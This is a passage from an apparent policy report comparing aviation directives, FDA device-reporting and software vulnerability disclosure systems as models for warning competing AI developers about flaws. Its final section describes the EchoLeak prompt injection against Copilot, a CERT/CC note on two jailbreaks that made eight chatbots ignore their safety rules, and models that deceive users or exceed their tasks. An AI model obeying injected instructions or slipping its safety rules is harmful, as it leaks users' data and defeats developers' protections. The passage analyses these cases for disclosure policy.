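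Missing information can't be the whole explanation, though. On November 10, under pressure from airlines, Boeing sent all its 737 customers a technical description of MCAS, and newspapers were writing about it within two days. Airlines had four months to study the system before the second crash. By then the larger problem was the remedy. The FAA had decided that the permanent solution was to change the design, but in the meantime it relied on pilots to manage aircraft that still had the same software and the same dependence on one sensor.

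In an estimate dated December 3, FAA staff calculated that the MAX could have more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people, if the directive was in force but MCAS was left unchanged. They assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly. A review board saw the estimate on December 11, and the FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The agency expected the rewrite to take until July 2019.

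That decision is easier to understand given that the forecast of 15 crashes was for a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, and fewer than 400 were in service. If the risk was spread evenly over the fleet's life, the chance of a crash before July was roughly 2 or 3 percent. An official could have seen a figure like that and decided to wait, although it is high for an airliner.

The figure's accuracy depended on the assumption about pilots. When Lion Air 610 crashed, the MAX had been in service for 17 months and the fleet had grown to about 240 aircraft. One crash is a poor basis for a rate, but if the fleet grew steadily, the crash implied a rate more than 50 times the estimated one. Either the staff expected the directive to remove almost all of the danger, or they regarded the first crash as very bad luck. The FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told the House Committee on Transportation and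 Infrastructure that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate.

Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft before March 10, 2019, when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. The next day, the FAA notified other countries that it had no data to justify action. By March 12, authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the MAX. The FAA grounded it on March 13, after Boeing showed it evidence that the two flights had behaved alike.

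US airlines had 74 of the 387 aircraft, so the foreign groundings affected most of the fleet. The countries that usually adopt the FAA's directives had kept the power to act without the FAA, and for a day or two this protected their passengers better than the FAA's system did.

In 2024 the FAA acted much more cautiously, and grounded the 737-9 after an accident with no deaths. The memory of the earlier MAX crashes surely contributed. The decision was also easier because mechanics can inspect a door plug in a day, while new flight software takes months. The MAX had already been out of service for 18 months when the committee published its report in September 2020. Regulators are more likely to send instructions instead when they have no quick repair to offer.

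### Customers and competitors

The closest AI equivalent to an airline is a company that builds its products on another firm's model. All companies using the same version of a model share a design more exactly than any two aircraft do. If one of them reported a dangerous failure in the model, the others would very probably be exposed to it too, so a test like the same-type-design test would be easy to pass.

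An authority might still have less need to write to those customers than the FAA has to write to airlines, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers can correct the fault for everyone at once. A warning matters more if customers have downloaded their own copies or have to change how they use the model until a correction is ready. In that case the MAX is a useful precedent, because customers would need to know how the faulty part works as well as which symptoms to look for. They would also need some assurance that the temporary measure was good enough.

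Rival AI developers are in the position of Boeing and Airbus, and directives do much less to spread a finding between competing manufacturers. A design fault in a Boeing aircraft does not by itself allow the FAA to issue a directive on an Airbus. Airbus engineers can read a Boeing directive, because the FAA publishes it, but nobody has to tell them that it matters or ask whether they have checked their own design.

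A directive can reach a competitor's aircraft if both manufacturers use the same part. Under eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the FAA can issue directives on engines, propellers and appliances as well as whole aircraft. General Electric's CF6 engine powers both Boeing and Airbus jets, so a directive on it can apply to both manufacturers' customers. Even then, the duty to comply falls on the aircraft's operator, and the directive doesn't require the rival manufacturer to look for similar faults elsewhere in its designs. Two AI developers would be in a comparable position if they used the same faulty software library, but not if they had separately trained models with a similar weakness.

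The notice about the 737-900ER is the better precedent for that second case. Because the notice was not an order, the FAA could send it based on the older model's resemblance to the newer one, without first finding an unsafe condition in the older model. An AI authority could write to competing developers on the same basis and ask them to run a particular test. Whether they ran it would depend on how much it cost and whether they thought an order might follow.

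## How the FDA turns device reports into warnings

In February 2015, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned hospitals that bacteria could survive cleaning inside duodenoscopes, flexible instruments that doctors pass down a patient's throat into the small intestine. Competing manufacturers' duodenoscopes were hard to clean for the same reason, and the FDA addressed its warning to all hospitals using any brand. Airworthiness directives rarely extend a finding about one manufacturer's product to its rivals' products. But the FDA issued its warning more than two years after the first known American outbreak began.

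### Who has to report, and by when

The eCFR section *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires a manufacturer to report to the FDA within 30 calendar days of receiving information that "reasonably suggests" one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again, so the rule covers near misses.

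The time limit for reporting starts earlier than it does in aviation because, under *21 CFR Part 803*, a device manufacturer counts as aware of a reportable event once any employee learns of it. Unlike the aviation rule, the device rule also covers harm caused by user error.

Hospitals, nursing homes and other "user facilities" have their own duties, as do importers.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
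|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, dangerous malfunctions | FDA | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection or the FDA asks |
| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| User facility | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| User facility | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
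| Doctors and patients | Anything they choose | FDA | None |

The FDA depends on manufacturers to pass on reports of injuries from facilities such as hospitals. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally, what are the reporting requirements that apply to me?*, a hospital that injures a patient with a faulty device has two weeks to tell the manufacturer, which then has 30 days to tell the FDA. If the manufacturer doesn't, the FDA may never learn of the injury.

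### A database to search and notices to receive

The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. Anyone can look up a device there and read the reporter's account of what happened, along with the product's model and lot numbers and codes for the type of problem. The FDA removes trade secrets, patients' personal details, and the names of the reporter and the hospital.

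According to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*, the agency receives over two million device reports a year. The files for 2025 contain more than nine times as many device records as those for 2010. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system for reports on all the products it regulates, and said the system would replace MAUDE in May and publish reports in real time.

The FDA says that it reviews every report, but with so many, specialists can hardly study each one. Staff look for unexpected deaths and injuries, and for clusters of similar reports about one device or type of device. They call such a pattern a signal, which means only that it deserves investigation. To find out whether the device is at fault, they can ask the manufacturer for more information, inspect its factory, and compare the reports with published studies and other data. They also have to decide whether the problem affects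 one product or every product of that kind. If they conclude that users need to know, the FDA can warn them in several ways.

Most recalls start with the manufacturer, which writes to its own customers and informs the FDA. The manufacturer may remove the device from use, repair it on site, rewrite the instructions or update the software. The FDA then classifies the recall by how dangerous the fault is and publishes the result. It can order a recall but rarely does. A recall normally informs only the people who use one company's product.

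Classification takes time, and many hospitals used to get no public notice from the FDA until it was finished. In November 2024 the agency began publishing "early alerts" for some kinds of device, and in September 2025 it extended them to all devices. An early alert describes a correction or removal that the FDA thinks is probably high-risk but has not finished classifying. The notice comes sooner, but it still concerns a product whose manufacturer has already decided to act.

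The FDA writes safety communications itself and can address them to users of a whole type of device. They are advice, so a hospital breaks no rule by ignoring one. Rival manufacturers can also read a safety communication, but it does not require them to examine their own products or reply.

Recipients of any of the three kinds of notice don't have to discover the problem themselves. A hospital that relies on MAUDE has to suspect a device before it knows what to search for, and may have to search under the names of brands it doesn't own. The FDA counted 319 reports about the duodenoscope infections between January 2010 and October 2015. Its files for 2010 to 2015 contain more than 3.6 million device records, so fewer than one in 10,000 concerned the infections.

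### Duodenoscopes

Doctors use duodenoscopes to drain bile and pancreatic ducts blocked by tumors or gallstones. American hospitals do this hundreds of thousands of times a year, and the alternatives are more invasive, according to the trade publication MD+DI. A wire running through a narrow channel controls the elevator, a small movable part at the instrument's tip. Hospitals clean and reuse the instrument, so any bacteria that survive in its crevices can infect the next patient.

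Manufacturers had tried to solve this problem by sealing the channel to keep contaminants out, but the closed-channel instruments proved especially hard to clean. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that Olympus and Fujifilm both made the change without filing a 510(k), the application in which a company shows the FDA that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA therefore could not review either change before hospitals began using the new instruments.

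Olympus learned of an outbreak linked to its duodenoscopes at a Dutch hospital in 2012, the year of the first known American outbreak. By late 2013 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had alerted the FDA to serious infections involving instruments from Olympus and at least one other manufacturer, according to *Outrage of the Month*, an article by the advocacy group Public Citizen. The FDA began to investigate how the instruments spread infection but did not warn hospitals for another 17 months.

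The press told the public about the infections before the FDA did. Senator Patty Murray later wrote that she became alarmed in January 2015, when reporters revealed infections at Virginia Mason hospital in Seattle, and that she asked her staff on the Senate health committee to investigate. The next month the *Los Angeles Times* described an outbreak at a UCLA hospital that had infected seven patients, three of whom had died. The FDA issued its safety communication on February 19, after that article appeared. By then the bacteria had infected at least 195 patients across the country, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Hospitals failed to report outbreaks linked to tainted scopes, Senate report says* (2016).

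*Preventable Tragedies*, published in January 2016 by Murray's staff on the committee's Democratic minority, blamed the FDA, Olympus and the hospitals. It found that at least 68 patients at seven American hospitals were infected during the 17 months the FDA spent investigating. Olympus's failure to act and to alert the FDA had probably contributed to at least 141 infections. At least 16 American hospitals had outbreaks, and none appeared to have properly filed the required report. Olympus said that it did not agree with all of the conclusions, but in 2018 its medical subsidiary pleaded guilty over missing reports about duodenoscopes and agreed to pay $85 million.

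Some of the hospitals did not know they had to report. The Senate staff found "a disconcerting lack of awareness" of the duty among hospitals, health departments and manufacturers. Outbreaks were also hard to recognize. Many of these infections involve bacteria that normally live in the human gut, so doctors could reasonably assume that a patient's own bacteria had caused the illness. The hospitals that made the connection were mostly large research hospitals with the expertise to investigate, and smaller hospitals may have had outbreaks that nobody noticed.

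The number of victims is therefore uncertain. The Senate staff counted at least 250 patients worldwide between 2012 and spring 2015. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *FDA Document Suggests Higher Number of Duodenoscope Incidents Than Previously Reported* (2016) cited the FDA's own reports for 2010 to October 2015, which mentioned as many as 404 infections in the US and abroad. The FDA thought that some reports described the same patients, and estimated that the reports covered 300 to 350 patients in total.

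The FDA had reasons to wait. In 2013 it did not know whether the design was at fault or hospitals were cleaning the instruments badly, and it had no proven remedy. A warning might have frightened patients into refusing a procedure they urgently needed. But two manufacturers' instruments had already caused similar infections, which was a good reason to suspect something they had in common. Hospitals could have tested their instruments for bacteria and looked for linked infections while the FDA worked out the cause. In December 2015 the FDA proposed a policy of telling the public about such signals earlier, based on preliminary data.

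When the FDA issued the safety communication, it could not establish how many duodenoscopes were contaminated. To find out, it ordered all three manufacturers that sold them in the United States, Olympus, Fujifilm and Pentax, in October 2015 to study how well hospitals cleaned them in practice. Early results, published in 2019, showed dangerous bacteria in up to about 5 percent of properly collected samples. Later that year the FDA recommended that hospitals move to designs with disposable parts. The order worked much like an NRC bulletin, except that the companies required to answer were competitors. The FDA issued it eight months after the warning and about two years after learning that the problem affected more than one brand.

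### Late reports and hidden ones

Many other manufacturers besides Olympus also sent reports late. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, examined more than 4.4 million manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. For each report, they compared the date the manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

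Manufacturers sent 71 percent of the reports within 30 days, 4.5 percent between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1 percent later than that. The remaining 15.5 percent had missing or unusable dates. BMJ Group's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, put the number of reports that missed the deadline at over 1.2 million, but that figure includes almost 700,000 with no usable date, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 were definitely late, including 1,004 reports of deaths.

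Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. Most companies can evidently meet the deadline, so the FDA could reduce late reporting considerably by pursuing a few manufacturers. BD, one of the companies with the most late reports, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that its reports came from a search of two million old service records after a 2020 inspection, and that it had not delayed reporting customers' complaints. If so, BD held back less than the dates suggest, although the FDA still got the information late. The study could not determine why any company was late or whether the delays harmed patients.

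From 1997 to June 2019, the FDA's Alternative Summary Reporting program let manufacturers ask to report well-understood problems with certain devices in quarterly batches. The FDA did not publish these files in MAUDE, its public database, because they did not fit the format. When it ended the program, it released the old data, more than six million records. The program generally excluded deaths, and from 2017 manufacturers had to file a public report giving the number of events in each batch. Even so, a surgeon who checked MAUDE before choosing a device could have found a few reports and reasonably concluded that problems were rare, when the FDA had thousands more.

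Manufacturers still file some reports as summaries, now within MAUDE. HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) describes a study by Alyssa Zhou and colleagues that found 6,308 summary reports between July 2019 and June 2025, covering 159,503 events. More than half missed the 30-day deadline. In 423 of them, the manufacturer wrote that the report covered one event when it covered several, so anyone adding up the totals would miss 11,902 events.

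### Devices that use AI

TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, illustrates what device reports can and can't establish. TruDi had been on sale for about three years when its owner announced in 2021 that machine learning had been added to the system. The FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries by then and has received at least 100 since, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). At least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, two of whom reportedly had strokes.

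That increase is a serious signal, but the reports alone do not give a failure rate, because nobody has to tell the FDA how many operations used the system. More surgeons may have used it after the change, and lawsuits and news coverage can prompt people to file more reports. The reports also can't show that the AI caused the injuries. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says they show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong. The company also says no credible evidence links the AI to the injuries.

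An investigator would want to know which version of the software was running in each operation. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* describes dozens of public fields, including the device's age and expiration date, but none specifically for the software version or the data the manufacturer used to train the AI. A reporter who knew these details could include them in the written account. Otherwise, someone reading two reports on the same product may be unable to tell whether they concern the same version.

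*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) covers 943 reports on AI-enabled devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies bacteria and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. Their manufacturers may have been more conscientious about reporting, so the counts don't show that those products were the worst. Both deaths in the sample appeared unrelated to the device. In another case, a manufacturer reported an injury after a heart test missed a patient's disease, then found that a human analyst had made the mistake.

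The reports were also less complete than those for other devices. None gave the location of the event, and 73 percent did not record whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43 percent for devices in general. Location matters more for AI than for most equipment, because a system trained on patients at one hospital may perform worse at another where the patients are different.

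Some AI failures would not appear even in a perfectly completed report. Suppose a device gives a patient an 80 percent chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The device may have been right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong. Nobody treating a single patient could see the error, and a system built on reports of individual events has no obvious way to record it. Babic and colleagues make the same point about gradual changes in a device's patients, and about devices that give very different answers for nearly identical patients.

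Recalls offer a rough check on how much the reports miss. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them. For 22 of those, the study found no matching report in MAUDE and no safety notice from any of 18 European countries. The search used device and manufacturer names, which would miss some matches, and a manufacturer can discover a fault through its own tests before anyone reports it. Still, someone watching only these public sources might have had no warning of about half the recalls.

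Manufacturers recalled 21 of the 77 devices with at least one report or notice, or 27 percent, compared with less than 3 percent of devices with none. This suggests that the reports are useful, but some may have come after the recall, so the figures don't show how well reports predict one.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about significant changes to a device's training data or the conditions in which people use it, and check how it performs across groups of patients. Such updates could reveal faults that no individual doctor would notice. But the manufacturer would have to know that something had changed, and a hospital may start using a device on a different kind of patient without telling anyone.

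## Whether software vulnerability systems can carry AI flaws to all developers

Nobody needs a license to sell ordinary software, so no agency has a complete list of the companies that should hear about a flaw. Vendors, independent researchers and a few publicly funded organizations keep a shared catalogue of known flaws and warn one another, mostly voluntarily. This system handles tens of thousands of flaws a year, including some in AI products. In April 2025 it produced a single warning that named eight companies' chatbots, the closest existing example of a relay among competing AI developers.

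### From a finder's report to a public record

Outsiders, such as customers or independent researchers, often find software flaws. Finders usually tell the vendor privately and give it time to prepare a fix before anyone publishes the flaw. Security specialists call this coordinated disclosure, and they call the agreed period of silence an embargo. Publishing immediately would inform attackers as well as users, but a finder who waits has little leverage over the vendor except the threat to publish anyway.

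Some reports never reach a person at the vendor. The AI Incident Database (2025) reproduces one finder's account of trying to report a software defect in ChatGPT. The finder says they received an AI-written message from OpenAI's support address pointing to a page of frequently asked questions, and that Microsoft's security team answered a web form with another AI-written message saying "case closed". The account gives only the finder's side, and security teams receive many worthless reports. But a vendor can't warn anyone else about a flaw its staff never read about.

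The next step is a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier, a public number for one known flaw that lets everyone refer to it the same way. The nonprofit MITRE runs the CVE program with money from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and many organizations, most of them vendors, can assign numbers themselves. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the vendor usually has the first chance to assign a number to a flaw in its own product. If the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses or does not respond within 72 hours, a body higher up in the program decides.

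A vendor is therefore the first to decide whether its own product has a flaw, much as an aircraft manufacturer decides whether a failure was reportable. In software, though, an outsider can dispute the vendor's decision.

A bare CVE record may contain little more than the name of the product and the type of flaw. The National Vulnerability Database, kept by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), used to add a severity score and a list of affected products to every record, a process called enrichment. Security tools use these details to check automatically whether a company runs the affected software. Without them, someone has to read the record and check by hand.

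In April 2026, NIST (2026) stopped trying to enrich every record. Submissions had grown 263 percent between 2020 and 2025. NIST had enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, and was still falling behind. It moved the backlog, which had been building since early 2024, into a category called "Not Scheduled". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, NIST now gives priority to flaws that CISA lists as used by attackers, and to flaws in software that the federal government uses or that a 2021 executive order defines as critical. SecurityWeek reported that NIST aims to enrich the flaws on CISA's list within a day.

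The number of new vulnerability records keeps growing, partly because AI now helps people find flaws. IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026) cites a forecast of 96,000 new records for 2026. At its 2025 pace, NIST would enrich fewer than half of them. The records NIST receives have also been getting harder for machines to use. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, says in Starks's *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (2026) that a "huge and growing percentage" of new records don't identify the software in machine-readable form.

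### CISA's list of exploited flaws

CISA publishes advisories about serious flaws, but following them is voluntary. It also keeps a shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which some organizations must act on. CISA adds a flaw to the catalog only if it has a CVE identifier, attackers have exploited it, and a remedy exists, according to Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?*.

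The duty falls on federal civilian agencies. On June 10, 2026, CISA (2026) issued Directive 26-04, which combined and revised two older directives. It sets deadlines for fixing a flaw according to how many of four risk criteria the flaw meets. If a flaw meets all four, the agency has three days to fix it and must also check whether anyone has already broken in, CyberScoop reported.

CISA can't order anyone else to do this. "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch," CISA's Chris Butera told AFCEA, a professional association for defense and government technology. He encouraged everyone else to treat the directives as best practice. The directive doesn't bind private contractors either, although CISA told agencies to review the contracts of firms that run their systems, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert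 from the law firm Wiley.

Organizations repair listed flaws sooner than other flaws. Bitsight (2024), which scans internet-facing systems and sells security ratings, found that organizations took 175 days to resolve half of the listed flaws it detected, compared with 621 days for half of the others.

It is harder to tell whether the list itself causes the difference. Attackers are already using every flaw on it, so companies would have hurried to fix many of them anyway. CISA also lists a flaw only once a remedy exists, while some flaws in the comparison group may have had none. According to Dark Reading's account of the same study, organizations fixed listed flaws of critical severity 2.6 times faster than unlisted ones, but fixed listed and unlisted flaws of medium severity at almost the same speed. If listing were the main cause, it should have sped up fixes for medium flaws too. More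 likely, it leads companies that were already worried to act faster. Even so, half of the listed flaws were still open after nearly six months.

These warnings mostly go to the people who use the faulty product. Like an airworthiness directive, a KEV entry requires nothing of the vendor's competitors.

### One flaw in many vendors' products

When competing vendors may all have the same flaw, they hear about it from one another or from a coordinator. The best-known coordinator in the United States is the CISA-sponsored CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University.

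The coordinator works out which vendors may have the flaw and contacts each one privately. The vendors test their products and prepare repairs during the embargo, and then everyone publishes on an agreed date. The vendors have to trust one another, because any vendor that discloses the flaw early exposes the customers of all the others. Adding vendors makes a leak more likely and gives the slowest vendor more influence over the date. But a vendor that is left out has no repair ready when the flaw is published, and it learns of the flaw on the same day as the attackers.

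The CVE Program doesn't require an embargo or any particular way of disclosing flaws. Its rules say that when a flaw isn't yet public and concerns several organizations that assign CVE numbers, those that know about it should work together on the numbering. A vendor that finds a flaw in a component from another supplier must tell that supplier if the supplier also assigns CVE numbers. No rule requires a vendor that finds a flaw in its own code to ask whether a rival has made the same mistake.

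The numbering can also hide the fact that different products have the same weakness. If several products have a flaw because they contain the same code, the flaw gets one identifier, but if they don't share the code, each product should get its own. That makes sense for repairs, since each vendor has to write a different patch. But two AI developers who trained their models separately would get two numbers for the same weakness, and nothing in the numbers would connect them.

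### Bugs, products and model behavior

AI companies also write ordinary software, which has ordinary bugs. In 2025 CERT/CC listed several flaws in "PyTorch Lightning 2.4.0 and earlier versions", a library that developers use to train models. The flaws were in how the library loads saved data, a common weak point that can let an attacker insert their own code. The CVE system can handle such flaws easily because the record gives a version number, so a developer can check which version it runs and replace it. If ten competing AI developers use the library, they can all use the same identifier.

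Products built on models can have flaws of their own. In 2025 Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to EchoLeak, a flaw in its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email that led the assistant to leak the recipient's private data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. SecurityWeek reported that a flaw in a ChatGPT feature could have given an outsider access to the underlying cloud systems. A researcher submitted it through OpenAI's bug bounty program, which pays for such reports, and OpenAI rated it high severity and patched it quickly.

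These flaws fit the CVE rules fairly well, even though customers have no version to look up or patch to install. The rules let a record identify an affected product by date and carry a tag for services that run only on the vendor's machines. The vendor can also say exactly what it changed.

But EchoLeak shows how much such a record can leave out. Copilot obeyed instructions hidden in a message, as language models generally tend to do. Microsoft could block that route to Copilot's data without fixing the tendency, and a rival's assistant might have had a similar vulnerability somewhere else. The record warned Microsoft's customers about Copilot but didn't list what other companies should check in their own assistants.

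The CVE system has the most trouble with unwanted behavior that comes from the model itself, such as giving dangerous instructions after a user's prompts get around its safety rules (a jailbreak). The system's rules forbid refusing to assign a CVE number solely because the product uses AI, but several things that are straightforward for ordinary software are uncertain for this kind of behavior.

The affected version of an AI product can be hard to specify in a vulnerability record. A developer can change the model, the hidden instructions it receives and the filters around it without changing the product's name, and two users may get different models on the same day. Including a date helps somewhat, but a company that built its product on the model may still be unable to tell whether its own copy behaves the same way.

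The fix is just as vague. A programmer can usually point to the faulty lines of code, but a developer whose model gives a dangerous answer may have to retrain it, add a filter or rewrite its instructions. Any of these might block the wording in the report but not a slightly different version. A CVE record can exist without a fix, but CISA's list requires one for every entry.

There is also no agreed way to show that a repair worked. An engineer can often check the repair of an ordinary bug by rerunning the input that caused the failure. But a model can respond differently to the same input, so one failed jailbreak attempt is weak evidence that the repair worked. If a jailbreak still works 5 percent of the time after the repair, someone who tries it ten times has a 60 percent chance of seeing it fail every time. A tester would need to see 59 failures in a row to be 95 percent confident that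 the true success rate was below 5 percent, and even that would cover only one way of phrasing the request.

It also isn't clear that a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. The CVE Program's definition includes behavior that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", and a developer's safety rules could well be such a policy. But under another rule, which the program reworded in August 2026, getting around an "inherently imperfect" means of detection or protection usually doesn't count. The program may have had antivirus software in mind, but a vendor could reasonably argue that a model's safety training is that kind of imperfect protection too.

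Some failures involve no attacker, such as when a model deceives its user or goes beyond its assigned task. Under the rules, these should not count as vulnerabilities if they don't harm security. The rules also discourage assigning numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available, which would exclude most failures that a developer sees in a model before releasing it.

### The 2025 warning about eight chatbots

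CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), public note VU#667211, was a test of how well the existing system handles this kind of flaw. Two people had each reported a way to make chatbots ignore their safety rules. Each method worked on several companies' chatbots with almost the same wording, and CERT/CC concluded that there was "a systemic weakness within many popular AI systems".

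CERT/CC began contacting vendors on March 6 and published the note 50 days later, on April 25. The note named services from eight companies, and seven of those companies appear in its table of vendors.

| Service named | Methods that worked | Vendor notified | Status and statement in the vendor table |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Both | March 6 | Unknown; no statement |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Both | March 6 | Unknown; no statement |
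| Gemini (Google) | Both | March 6 | Unknown; no statement |
| Mistral AI | Both | March 6 | Unknown; no statement |
| DeepSeek | Both | March 6 | "Not affected" by the first method, unknown for the second; statement dated March 27 |
| Meta AI (Meta) | First only | March 18 | Unknown; no statement |
| Grok (X) | Both | April 8 | Unknown; no statement |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Both | No entry | No entry |

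Meta had 38 days' warning before publication and X had 17. The table doesn't show whether or when CERT/CC contacted Microsoft.

DeepSeek was the only company whose statement CERT/CC published. DeepSeek called the problem "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as unaffected by the first method, but the same note lists DeepSeek's service among those on which the method worked. Readers of the note can't tell whether DeepSeek had fixed the problem, disputed the test or only objected to the label.

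The result is similarly unclear for the others. CERT/CC wrote that "various affected vendors" had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but it didn't name them. Some vendors may have answered privately. An earlier note by CERT/CC's Cullen, about a similar problem in ChatGPT alone, includes a reply from OpenAI and the news that it had mitigated the flaw. Perhaps vendors see less reason to answer publicly when all their competitors are affected too. CERT/CC also considered the two methods low severity on their own, and developers routinely deal with jailbreaks.

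CERT/CC's machine-readable record of the note lists no CVE identifiers or severity scores. Without CVE identifiers, NIST had no CVE record to enrich, security tools had no number to search for, and CISA could not have added the flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities even if criminals had used them. A developer that CERT/CC hadn't named would have had to come across the note on its own.

Even without a law on AI incidents, CERT/CC received a report, decided that the problem was general and told at least seven competing developers about it. But it could only ask for replies and publish the ones it received. Unlike the NRC, it could not make the companies show that their changes worked.

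The two reports also came from outsiders, who were free to share them. If OpenAI had discovered the same weakness in its own tests, CERT/CC would have learned about it only if OpenAI had chosen to report it. The finders had also already done the difficult work of testing the methods on several companies' products. A developer reporting a failure in its own model would normally know much less about whether its rivals had the same problem.

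### Whether to extend CVE or build something new

One response is to make room for model behavior in the CVE system, where AI-related flaws have been appearing for years. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) sorted the records from 2021 to 2025 into flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain and attacks on the AI itself. Under the program's rules, an organization that assigns CVE numbers should assign one even if it can't decide whether something is a vulnerability, so that people can discuss the problem. If people come to agree about a type of "Vulnerability-like" issue, the program must consider changing its rules. Members of the CVE Board, which approves the rules, have discussed publishing guidance on AI that separates vulnerabilities from general weaknesses and from the attacks that exploit them.

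NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, argues the opposing case in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. It accepts that malicious prompts and poisoned training data look like vulnerabilities, but says they don't fit the CVE definition, so CVE numbers should be assigned to the software around the model. EchoLeak supports this view, because Microsoft could repair Copilot without a new kind of record. The argument is less convincing for VU#667211, where the model's own safety rules failed. Adding a filter to one chatbot wouldn't help the developer of another, who mainly needed to know that the weakness existed.

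A practical objection is that the catalogue is already overloaded. People constantly find new jailbreaks, and many are small variations on old ones. If each variation got a number for each model it worked on, the records would multiply quickly and most would be out of date within weeks. CVE records must also be public, which is a problem when nobody knows how to fix the weakness.

A shared weakness may fit better in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a companion catalogue already used to classify flaws in CVE records. Its entries describe a kind of mistake rather than one product's instance of it, which is closer to what a competing developer needs to know. Developers could use an entry to work out what to test for, without a separate record for every chatbot. But the entry wouldn't show which products had failed or how urgent the problem was, and nobody would have to respond to it.

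The other response is to build a separate channel. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, modeled on the organizations through which banks or power companies exchange warnings about attacks. It was still a proposal in January 2026, when the security blog Rootshell (2026) summarized the case for it. The blog argued that CVE is designed for flaws in code, whereas an AI flaw may lie in a dataset or a trained model. Poisoned data can also keep corrupting later models for months after someone fixes the original training process.

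Such a center could pass on a warning without publishing it, which CVE can't do. But it would have the usual weaknesses of voluntary exchange. If its members were a few large developers, it might serve them well but do little for a smaller company with a similar model.

The CVE Program has given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary permission to assign numbers to flaws that their models discover in certain software, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI 'vulnpocalypse'*. Under the terms of the six-month trial, set out in the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, the companies must have humans validate what their models find and must leave the numbering to vendors that assign their own CVE numbers. They must also notify the vendor before publishing a flaw of medium or high severity. The trial gives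 the two developers some practice at warning other firms about software flaws, but it doesn't require them to report how their own models misbehave.

### Funding in Washington and a new duty in Europe

The CVE system is also precarious, which any plan to add more AI flaws to it must take into account. In April 2025, CISA extended the government's contract with MITRE for 11 months just before it expired, as Engadget's *Database for cybersecurity vulnerabilities secures last-minute government funding* reported. CISA has since said it will keep paying. But even the CVE Board cannot see what the new contract contains, according to ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa*.

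In June 2026, supporters planned to write CISA's role in the cyber vulnerability program into law through an amendment to the annual defense bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*). By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could stop the program from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). A legal definition of a vulnerability written for ordinary software could make it harder to include AI flaws later.

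CISA's own plan, published in September 2026, is to improve the quality of the records. It covers governance, wider participation, data systems and the content of the records, but sets no deadlines. The CVE Program's July conference on AI ended without clear consensus on larger changes, according to its *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026).

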